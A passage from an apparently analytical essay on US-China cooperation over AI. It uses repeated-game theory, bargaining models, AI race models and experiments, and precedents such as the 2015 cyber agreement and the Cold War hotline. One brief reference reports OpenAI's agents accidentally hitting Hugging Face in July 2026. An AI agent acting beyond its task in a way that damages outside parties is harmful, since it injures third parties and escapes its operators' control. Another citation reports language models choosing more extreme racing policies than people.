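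The United States and China will have to deal with each other for decades, even if their dialogue ends. The calculation still applies, because the condition on δ is the same if q is instead the chance that the deal lapses for some outside reason and both sides return to the open race. Talks can therefore make a particular deal less likely to lapse and help each side notice breaches sooner, but they do not create the long future in which the two countries must deal with each other. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats the ability to tell cooperation from defection and respond in kind as a condition for reciprocity to work. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (2011), the online edition of a 1985 article by Axelrod and Keohane, adds that reciprocity depends on links between issues and on the institutions in which governments negotiate.

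### What the calculation assumes

The quarterly figure assumes that payoffs shrink with the period, so a quarter of cheating brings a quarter of a year's gain. AI may not work like that, because a single secret training run could produce a model whose advantage lasts. If one undetected quarter brought as much as a whole year of cheating, the limit would drop from 57 percent to about 17 percent, and quarterly checks would be hardly better than yearly ones.

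All three figures also assume that each side detects every breach. Satellites can count missile silos, but a training run takes place inside a company's data centre and looks much like any other computing job. If a year of cheating has only an even chance of being detected, the yearly limits fall from 47 to 30 percent and from 16 to about 6 percent. A government that thinks a race would do it little harm could then keep the deal only if relations with its rival were exceptionally stable.

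The game also models each country as a single player that knows both sides' payoffs, but private companies make most of the moves in AI. It does not establish that governments actually respond to each other in kind; only measuring their behaviour could do that.

### Mistaken breaches and forgiveness

Tit for tat handles cheating well but mistakes badly. Suppose both sides are keeping the deal when an American agency wrongly concludes that China has broken it. The United States retaliates in the next round, while China, having seen only American cooperation, still cooperates. In the following round, China retaliates while the United States, having seen China cooperate, returns to the deal. They keep taking turns punishing each other until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads them into an open race.

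In the long run, such a pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each cell of the payoff table. Each player's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 if nobody ever misread anything. This average does not depend on how often mistakes occur. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline, because they start fewer feuds but also interrupt them less often. The delay matters a great deal for governments, since an arrangement that lasts ten years with one false alarm may never come near the long-run average.

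Forgiveness is the usual remedy. A player using generous tit for tat overlooks some apparent breaches at random, so that the rival cannot predict which ones. The payoffs determine how many it can overlook without making cheating profitable. A rival that cheats once gains 2 and loses 3 in the next round if the victim retaliates. If the victim forgives a share g of breaches, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − g), which is at least 2 only if g is at most one third. Discounting would make the safe share slightly smaller. At a rate of one third, a false alarm leads on average to two real breaches before one side forgives.

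The safe rate of forgiveness is lower when a side thinks an open race would do it little harm. With P at 2.5, a rival that cheated in every round against a one-in-three forgiver would average more than 3, so the victim can safely forgive only one breach in five. Each false alarm then leads to four real breaches on average. Governments that don't fear a race therefore have more reason to prevent misreadings.

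Mistaking an AI accident for an attack would be such a misreading. If OpenAI's agents had hit a Chinese ministry in July 2026 instead of Hugging Face, and Beijing had retaliated within a week, it would have been retaliating for an accident that OpenAI did not yet know it had caused. Quick retaliation makes cheating less attractive, but it leaves less time to learn whether anyone cheated.

An incident channel could ease this conflict by letting the accused side explain before the other retaliates. No foreign ministry will choose at random which attacks to forgive, but it could ask for an explanation first, or respond with less harm than it suffered. The limit on forgiveness still applies, because a rival that knows its accidents will be excused can disguise attacks as accidents. An explanation will be more persuasive if it comes with something a hostile government would be reluctant to give,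 such as access to the logs of the model involved.

### If the race has a last round

Cooperation in the repeated game depends on there always being a next round. If the first to build artificial general intelligence leaves its competitors behind for good, as many American developers expect, the year that happens is the last round. Nobody can later punish a breach made that year, so both sides will cheat. Knowing this, neither has anything to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first, so cooperation never begins.

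This argument requires both sides to know the date of the last round. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives it little weight because the result disappears under small changes to the game, such as making the players unsure when it will end. An uncertain end becomes part of q. If each year brings a 10 percent chance that someone wins the race for good and an independent 10 percent chance that politics destroys the deal, the combined risk is 19 percent a year. Cooperation survives that risk when P is 1, but not when P is 2.5 and the checks are yearly.

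The reply is persuasive while the end seems distant and equally uncertain to both governments, but it weakens as the end approaches. If both come to expect that the yearly risk will pass the tolerable limit in, say, 2030 and stay above it, then 2030 effectively becomes the last round and the backward reasoning starts from that date. The leading side may also know more than its rival. A company whose internal models are well ahead of its public ones can see a decisive advance coming while everyone else is still guessing, and it could cheat when the other side least expects it.

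How serious the objection is also depends on whether governments expect the AI race to end. If China sees several races, as Scott Kennedy believes, Beijing has no particular year after which future dealings stop mattering. But an American government that did expect such a year could still break the deal first, and Chinese officials who knew this would have reason to prepare for it.

### If relative gains matter more

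In the basic game, each side cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, objected in 1988 that states also watch how much their partners gain, because a partner may later use those gains against them. He expressed a state's satisfaction as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is the other side's, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between the two.

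For the payoffs above, the formula leaves R and P unchanged, because both sides receive the same in those cases. T rises from 5 to 5 + 5k, because the cheater values its lead as well as its payoff, so cheating becomes more attractive. The required δ becomes (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k). If k is 1, meaning that a state cares as much about the gap as about its own payoff, the highest tolerable risk falls from 47 to about 18 percent a year. For a side with P at 2.5, it falls from 16 to about 2 percent. Cooperation remains possible in theory, but hardly any relation between rivals has a risk that low.

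The political scientists Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that such concerns vary with the circumstances. Powell argued that a gap in gains matters when a rival could profitably turn it into military force, which depends on how costly war would be. Snidal showed that the worry fades as the number of states grows, since a loss relative to one partner may be a gain relative to several others. Fearon adds that anyone claiming relative gains blocked a deal must show that leaders feared future military danger or economic extortion. He finds little sign of such fears in Grieco's main case, trade talks between the United States and the European Community.

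These replies work less well for AI than for trade. Two countries lead the field, and Snidal's reply is weakest when there are only two. The technology also has military uses, and Washington restricts chip exports to China because it fears them, so Fearon's test is easier to pass. The objection is therefore strong against any deal that would limit the capability of either side's models. It is much weaker against a deal to warn each other of accidents or to stop terrorists from obtaining models, because cheating on such a deal would give the cheater hardly any lead.

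Tingley studies bargaining in which one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A higher chance of continued interaction then makes war more likely, because the side that expects to lose ground has more reason to fight now if it values the future highly and thinks it will arrive. A government convinced that its rival was about to build a decisively better model would be in this position, and the prospect of many more years of dealings could make it less willing to wait.

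### A long future and hard bargaining

Two governments have to agree on a deal before they can keep or break it. Fearon argues that the repeated game leaves out this stage, and that agreeing is harder when governments expect to deal with each other far into the future.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states must settle on one of two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. In the second, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they have chosen. A cheater gains until the other side detects the breach and responds, so better monitoring and greater patience both make deals easier to enforce.

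Patience has the opposite effect in the first phase. If a deal will last for decades, winning the better version brings a benefit every year, while a further year of delay costs a patient state little. When both deals are enforceable and the states do not settle at once, Fearon's formula for the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference in value between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the discount rate. As r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

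In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20 percent more to a state than the worse one, both measured against having no deal, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63 percent. At a discount rate of 5 percent, close to the one in the examples above, the expected delay rises to two years and the chance of agreement within the first year falls to about 39 percent. These figures describe the slowest outcome consistent with the model. In other outcomes, one side gives in sooner.

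Fearon illustrates the argument with arms control in the early Cold War. In the 1950s Washington insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow saw as a cover for spying. When an American envoy promised that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Neither side bargained very seriously, as the model predicts for deals that nobody could enforce. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered tests that each side could detect from a distance, and reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles. Once monitoring was feasible, the main obstacle was agreeing on terms, above all which missiles to count and what levels to set.

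In Fearon's reading, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred to wait for a better deal. Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. American officials who believe that chip controls will eventually weaken China's AI industry have the same reason to wait, and so do Chinese officials who expect their own chips to catch up.

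US-Chinese talks on AI still resemble the 1950s more than the 1970s, because neither side can verify what the other trains. Fearon expects governments in this position to discuss how monitoring might work, sign vague agreements for political reasons, or not bargain at all. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI fits the second case, although the meeting was so short that lack of time might also explain the vagueness. If Fearon's model is right, hard bargaining over AI will begin only after verification becomes possible.

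The objection has limits, some of which Fearon points out. States can usually offer compromises, and with more than two possible deals the theory no longer gives a clear prediction about delay. The formula also predicts quick agreement under some conditions. If the two deals differed by only a fifth as much as in Fearon's example, the expected delay would fall from a year to about ten weeks. If having no agreement were twice as harmful, perhaps after a frightening accident, the delay would fall from a year to six months. For an incident channel, the possible deals differ little and having no agreement could do great harm, so hard bargaining cannot easily explain why Washington and Beijing have been slow to staff theirs.

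In Fearon's account, states also settle sooner when the benefits of a deal will last only a limited time. A one-year arrangement on testing models would therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent one, though each side would have less to lose by breaking it.

### Recent models of AI races

The race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, may be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models it as a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to winning, because the race could destroy both. In the notation used here, R is greater than T, so the required δ is below zero and cooperation doesn't depend on the prospect of future dealings. But each side must still believe that the other will hold back, because mutual racing is also stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead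 countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

If governments do see the race this way, contact would help mainly by letting each convince the other of what it fears. The Chinese delegation's dismissal of runaway AI in Geneva suggests that Beijing did not see the race this way, or did not want to admit that it did.

In the model that economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger determines which game the players are in. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed share g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap grows. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β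 with its rival's.

The result depends on the "effective hazard", a single constant rate of disaster that makes racing exactly as valuable to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study keeps both firms permanently in step with safety research.
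- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to keep pace together. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep either of two racing firms from slowing down alone.

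Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. When the danger is high enough, the firms can keep pace whatever the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, they can do so only if the delay is short, because a firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival notices. If safety research advances at half of full speed and deployment comes six months after development, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could shorten the delay. For governments, the equivalent would be regular reports on unreleased models, which are far more sensitive than warnings about accidents.

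Monitoring does not help in every model. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can never start again. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. Trust matters just as much. If each firm thinks the other would probably never stop under any circumstances, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Only much faster detection removes the temptation to wait. If pausing is hard to reverse, then, knowing modestly more about each other's laboratories could lead Washington and Beijing to delay a pause. This problem does not arise in the September model,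 where firms can resume development at any time.

Fudenberg and Koh write about companies and suggest only in footnotes that their models might apply to the United States and China. The firms in their models lose only profits in a disaster, so a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason for restraint. But it might also value military superiority, which the models leave out. Both models assume that the players know how dangerous each level of capability is, which nobody knows for AI.

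*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a race of this sort. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. This risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

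Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did predict them. In the fullest statistical models, a player whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of doing the same. Players who fell behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, and those who began with unsafe development tended to continue choosing it.

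Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need confirmation in a new experiment. Unsafe development in the game threatened only the player who chose it, unlike the dangers that most concern governments. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, and ministries might behave differently. A later paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), uses the same rules with language models as the players, extends the game to more than two companies, and reports that the models follow more extreme policies than people do.

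If the human results hold up, they both support and complicate the case for contact. People matched their rival's conduct, consistent with the theory of reciprocity, but they matched recklessness as well as caution. Players also took more risks when they were losing, even though the rules and the rival were the same. A Chinese government that believed it was falling behind might therefore cut corners on safety however often its officials met the Americans, and new limits on its access to chips would strengthen that belief.

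## Restraint: how to recognise it and whether contact produces it

In the repeated game, a player sees whether the other has kept the deal, but governments often see only that nothing has happened. The rival may have held back, but it may also have lacked the means, feared punishment or never wanted to act. If a government cannot tell which, it does not know whether there was any restraint to reciprocate.

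### Four reasons for not acting

A state shows restraint only if it would have gained from acting had its rival done nothing in return. Call this gain b. It leaves out the rival's response because a state that expects retaliation would not gain from acting. A rival that finds out can stop cooperating, in which case the state loses F, and can also impose new harm such as sanctions, in which case the state loses a further H. If the chance of discovery is d, the state holds back when b is less than d × (F + H).

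| Why the state does not act | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It has no such option | A government short of advanced chips pledges not to train the largest models |
| No wish to act | b is zero or less | A government keeps officers in charge of its missiles because it trusts no machine with them |
| Restraint | b is positive but less than dF | A government stays out of a rival's networks to keep the rival's cooperation |
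| Deterrence | b is at least dF but less than d(F + H) | A government stays out because it expects sanctions |

The same state can move between rows. With b = 3, F = 4 and H = 6, it shows restraint if its rival has a 90 percent chance of finding out, because 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is more than b. At 50 percent it holds back only because new harm is also threatened, and at 20 percent it goes ahead. Contact can plausibly raise F by giving both sides more cooperation to lose, whereas H comes from sanctions and weapons. When either loss alone would outweigh b, observers cannot tell from the state's conduct which one mattered.

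Outsiders cannot measure these quantities, so they have to ask rougher questions:

- Has the state shown that it can do the thing?
- Did it do so before, or have its own officers asked for it?
- Did it hold back before its rival made threats, or go on holding back after the threats lapsed?
- Would the rival notice if it stopped?

The last question is not part of the definition, but a government can hardly return restraint that it cannot see.

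### The nuclear statement of 2024

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both countries have nuclear weapons and advanced AI, so either could have handed the decision to a machine, but it is much harder to show that either wanted to. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that a month before the Lima statement, an American national security memorandum had prohibited using AI to get round launch procedures. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he was not claiming that anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Brookings goes further, arguing that each side would have kept humans in charge whatever the other did, and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

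China may have given up a little more. It had long resisted nuclear arms talks and, as a reporter pointed out to Sullivan, had recently refused to join a declaration in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches. Asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did. By agreeing in Lima, Beijing conceded a diplomatic position and risked some friction with Moscow, but it did not have to change its arsenal.

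Nobody could check the commitment either. The text in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) provides for no inspections or reports and does not define control. A state would arguably comply if an officer had two minutes to approve a strike that software recommended, based on a warning that software also produced. The statement does not mention the earlier work of detecting and assessing an attack, where militaries have most to gain from AI. Because a rival cannot see inside command software, d is close to zero, so a government that wanted to automate the decision would risk little by breaking its word.

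Sullivan defended the statement by arguing that governments have to start with basic principles and build from there. He thought it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in either field. He later conceded in his Asialink essay that the statement might sound like "low-hanging" fruit. The statement may still have some effect inside each government. Dawn reports that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the American wording, so a general in either country who proposed automation would have to argue against his own president's public position. That effect depends on later leaders caring about the statement, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that the next administration would act on it.

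### The understanding on military decisions

The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen concerns an option both militaries want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. In the United States, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Requiring a person to approve every decision would slow both countries down, so keeping to such a rule would be restraint in the full sense.

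What either side has given up depends on which of Bessent's three versions the leaders meant. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) finds no published rules and no way to check them. If a person only has to approve the start of a major operation, both militaries can probably carry on as planned, since few commanders would let a machine start a war anyway. Neither government has announced that it will cancel or change a programme.

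Both governments reported the nuclear statement, but they gave up little by making it. The military understanding could restrict them a great deal, but only Washington has described it as an agreement about armed forces. It would also be hard to monitor, because a drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other.

Domestic law would be easier for a rival to see. Frudd mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and skills as the American military adopts AI. Congress has not passed them. If it did, Beijing would have better evidence of American restraint than a television interview provides, although a law with a broad exception for emergencies would add little evidence.

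### Costly signals and graduated concessions

Contact might produce restraint by helping rival governments exchange concessions that neither would risk all at once. The psychologist Charles Osgood set out a method for this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return. The rival must be able to verify the step. The government invites a response but does not demand one. It keeps making concessions for a while if none comes, and takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to retaliate.

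In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the test ban treaty followed within two months. Supporters often cite this announcement, but it was a smaller concession than it looked, because both superpowers had finished large series of tests the year before and could continue testing underground.

Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), explains when such a step should persuade a rival. A costly signal is an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that Washington would honour a deal, and a trustworthy government would make a certain gesture nine times in ten. If a hostile government would make it just as often, Beijing's estimate stays at 30 percent. If a hostile government would make it only one time in ten, the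 estimate rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 percent. By this standard the Lima statement conveyed very little, because a government that intended to automate its nuclear forces could also have signed it.

Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections and destroyed more missiles than the Americans did. He also withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million. A leader who planned to attack western Europe would have had good reason to avoid these steps.

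The best objection is that a hostile state could fake any concession small enough to be safe, and a concession large enough to be convincing may be too dangerous to make. Kydd replies that a trustworthy state values cooperation enough to take a risk that a hostile state would not. That reply is weaker for AI if a country could lose a lasting lead by pausing briefly. The theory also gives sustained contact only a modest role. Western governments could use satellites to watch Soviet tanks leave, whether or not they were talking to Moscow. Talks could help them judge why the tanks were leaving, which mattered because some in the West attributed Gorbachev's concessions to economic weakness.

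### Socialisation of officials

Alastair Iain Johnston looks for a deeper change in *Social States* (2008), a study of China in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. He asks whether taking part changed how Chinese officials behaved, apart from any rewards or threats, and distinguishes three processes:

- Mimicking: newcomers copy what others do because they do not yet know how the institution works.
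- Social influence: officials want status and approval, and want to avoid disgrace, even if their own views stay the same.
- Persuasion: they come to believe something new about their interests or about what is right.

Johnston's most striking example is China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would keep China at a large disadvantage. Johnston finds no side payment or threat that would explain the decision and attributes much of it to China's concern for its image. He also finds signs of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security dialogue, where participating Chinese officials grew more comfortable with multilateral talks.

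Persuasion would be especially valuable for AI because it changes b itself. An official who becomes convinced that automated launch is reckless no longer wants it, and will avoid it even where nobody could find out. Strictly speaking, this is no longer restraint, because contact has removed the desire that the official would have had to restrain.

But the officials who attend such meetings rarely make the decisions. China built its outposts in the South China Sea while it still belonged to the forum, so whatever its diplomats had learned there did not stop the building. A ministry may also send people who already favour dialogue, which makes the meetings look more persuasive than they are. Both governments changed their lead institutions on AI between 2024 and 2026, so officials had little time to influence one another.

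Social influence is also harder to apply to a dialogue between two rivals, because it depends on an audience whose approval matters. Most of the world's governments were watching the test-ban negotiations. China, however, refused the Seoul declaration in front of many governments and accepted a similar principle with only one, so concern for its image before a wide audience does not explain the nuclear statement well.

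### Trust between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) begins with a gap in the theory of costly signals. A leader who is sure that a rival is hostile can explain away almost any gesture as a trick or a sign of weakness. Wheeler argues that meeting face to face can create a bond between leaders, after which each interprets the other's signals accurately and stops guarding against betrayal. His main example is Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev, who met in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, before Gorbachev had made most of the concessions that Kydd describes.

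A leader can also bond with someone who is deceiving him or who does not control his own army. Wheeler's book includes the February 1999 meeting in Lahore between the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif. Within months their countries were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir, where Pakistani troops had crossed the line of control. How much Sharif knew of the operation remains disputed.

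Sullivan said that the candour between Biden and Xi, who had dealt with each other for more than ten years, had helped them through difficult periods. But Biden's officials kept restricting chip exports and told reporters that they would urge the next administration to continue. In an interview after Shenzhen, Bessent called Chinese AI models dangerous, said that the United States had to stay ahead and, according to The Straits Times, insisted that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition. In both cases the leaders may have been frank or friendly, but their governments continued to guard against each other.

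### The cyber agreement of 2015

The closest precedent for a US-Chinese AI accord concerns hacking for commercial gain. By 2013 American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In February of that year the security company Mandiant linked a Chinese army unit to intrusions at 141 firms in 20 industries (Morrison 2019, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*). President Obama raised the matter with Xi in June. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, the first time it had brought such charges against agents of a state. China responded by suspending the two governments' working group on cyber issues.

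Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyber attacks in April 2015. In September, shortly before Xi was due in Washington, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies and individuals. Morrison writes that this appears to have prompted Beijing to send a high-level delegation for four days of talks.

Obama and Xi announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" intended to give companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, and the words "knowingly" and "intent" were open to dispute. Washington had always denied stealing secrets for its companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing. China also officially denied doing so, but on the American view of the evidence it was promising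 to stop something it had done profitably for years.

The agreement also set up procedures that the AI talks still lack. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help, and officials could use a hotline to escalate disputed cases. The fact sheet named the agencies on both sides. *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch* (Lynch and Johnson) presented the ministerial dialogue as a way to ensure that both countries kept their commitments. Obama did not rely on the dialogue alone, and threatened sanctions against persistent hackers on the day he announced the deal (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*).

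### What the intrusion counts show

FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published the best-known measurement of what happened next, *Redline Drawn* (2016). Its analysts examined 72 groups they suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. They found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and May 2016, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) puts the monthly figure at more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

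FireEye counted the intrusions active in each month, so one that lasted half a year was counted six times. Shorter intrusions would therefore lower the monthly count even if just as many occurred. Victims can take months to discover an intrusion, so the latest figures are probably too low. The analysts could see only what their customers and investigations revealed, and often could not tell whether stolen data served a company or an army. But FireEye had little commercial reason to exaggerate the fall. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016) reports that FireEye cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million.

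The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The cyber working group had just stopped meeting, although the wider Strategic and Economic Dialogue continued, so contact on cyber issues cannot explain why the decline began. The indictments of May 2014 fit the timing much better. FireEye gives weight to American pressure and public exposure, but also to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against officers who used state resources for private ends. If Xi wanted to end freelance hacking for his own reasons, some of the decline resulted from neither restraint nor deterrence.

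The agreement may have contributed to the later part of the fall. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly meant to avoid embarrassing him, but described it as part of a decline already under way. Thirteen of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. According to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought several causes had contributed to the decline, including the threat of sanctions.

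### The return of theft

The ministerial dialogue met in December 2015, twice in 2016 and, in a new form, in October 2017 under President Trump. Morrison writes that the trade dispute may then have led to its suspension. In March 2018 the American trade representative reported that China was still stealing commercial secrets. The consultant Paul Triolo said in CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* that the report amounted to a finding that Beijing had violated the accord.

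By November, US officials were saying that theft was increasing. USTR's *Update Concerning China’s Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) quotes Attorney General Jeff Sessions saying that China had obviously not kept its commitment, and cites a National Security Agency official who had seen a resurgence over the past year. USTR was defending tariffs on Chinese goods at the time and had reason to stress the worst evidence, but private security companies also reported that Chinese hacking was growing and that dormant groups had become active again.

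American intelligence officials gave a more mixed account. In August 2018 one testified that Chinese activity continued "at volumes significantly lower than" before the 2015 commitments. Morrison points out that the government had published no statistics that could settle the matter. The statements are compatible if theft fell steeply and then partly rebounded. Hackers had also become better at hiding, so the true level may have been higher than reported.

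In September 2018 the technology chief of CrowdStrike, another security company, said the increase had lasted about a year and a half. If he was right, it began in early 2017, months before Washington opened its trade investigation and while the ministerial dialogue was still meeting, so regular contact did not prevent it. The United States could still legally impose sanctions, but nobody outside Beijing knows whether Chinese officials believed that a new president would do so over hacking.

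### Contact and pressure in 2015

Pressure is a more likely cause of the change in Chinese conduct than contact. Hacking began to fall when the indictments came, and Beijing sent its delegation when sanctions seemed close. In the terms used above, this looks more like deterrence than restraint, though Xi's domestic reforms also contributed an uncertain amount to the fall. None of the three theories of contact describes the sequence well. Washington began with threats, whereas Osgood recommended beginning with concessions. Officials had hardly begun to meet when most of the fall occurred, and Obama was still threatening Xi when they announced the deal.

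Contact did give the pressure a specific goal. A threat can stop a rival only if the rival knows what it must do to end the threat, and the four days of talks helped to settle a rule that both governments could state in the same words. Xi could accept that rule without admitting past theft. The Group of 20, which includes both countries, adopted nearly the same language in November 2015. This added the kind of audience that social influence requires in Johnston's account. The later meetings also gave officials a procedure for asking about particular attacks.

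Two conditions that helped in 2015 are missing from the understanding on military AI. Thefts by hackers left traces on the victims' networks, where private companies could find and count them, whereas the software that controls a Chinese or American drone leaves the other side nothing to inspect. Obama also tied the threat of sanctions to the hacking he wanted to stop, but American chip controls do not depend on how China's military uses AI. Bessent promised the day after the Shenzhen meeting that the controls would stay in place, so Beijing has no reason to expect relief in return for keeping humans in control.

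## Practised channels in past crises: Washington and Moscow, India and Pakistan

One assumption behind the case for lasting contact is that a line officials use in ordinary times works better in an emergency than one they keep in reserve. The hotline and ministerial meetings that came with the 2015 cyber agreement can't test this because, as far as is publicly known, they never faced a crisis. Channels between Washington and Moscow, and later between India and Pakistan, have been through crises, so their record can be used to test the assumption.

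Routine traffic on a hotline could help in a crisis because both sides would already know that the equipment works and who answers at the other end. They would also know what normal traffic looks like, so an odd message or silence would stand out. But a leader may still choose not to use the line, or may use it to lie.

### Slow letters in October 1962

On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter that suggested a way out of the Cuban crisis. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encipher and telegraph it, and the last part reached Washington almost twelve hours after the embassy received the letter. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which added the demand that the United States withdraw its missiles from Turkey. On 28 October Khrushchev again used the radio, the fastest means he had, to announce that he would remove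 the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his embassy's coded telegrams by bicycle.

A direct line would have saved most of those hours, but the two letters would still have contradicted each other, since Khrushchev sent both on purpose.

Washington and Moscow had a well-practised private channel before the Cuban missile crisis, and it did harm. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, dozens of times since the spring of 1961. *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), by the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, describes how Khrushchev used Bolshakov to assure the Kennedys that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. Bolshakov seems not to have known this was false. The Kennedys might have been more suspicious of the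 same message from a stranger.

### The hotline in 1967 and 1973

Eight months after the crisis, on 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva establishing a direct link. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists) obliges each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its own leader. The link was a teleprinter, so each side received a written text that it could translate and think about. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

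Leaders did not practise on the Washington-Moscow hotline. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, the US government thought the link should generally be reserved for emergencies that moved too fast for normal consultation, although other uses would not make it less effective. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a U.S. Department of Defense paper sent to the White House in 1977, makes the same distinction, describing ordinary diplomatic circuits as adequate when time is not critical.

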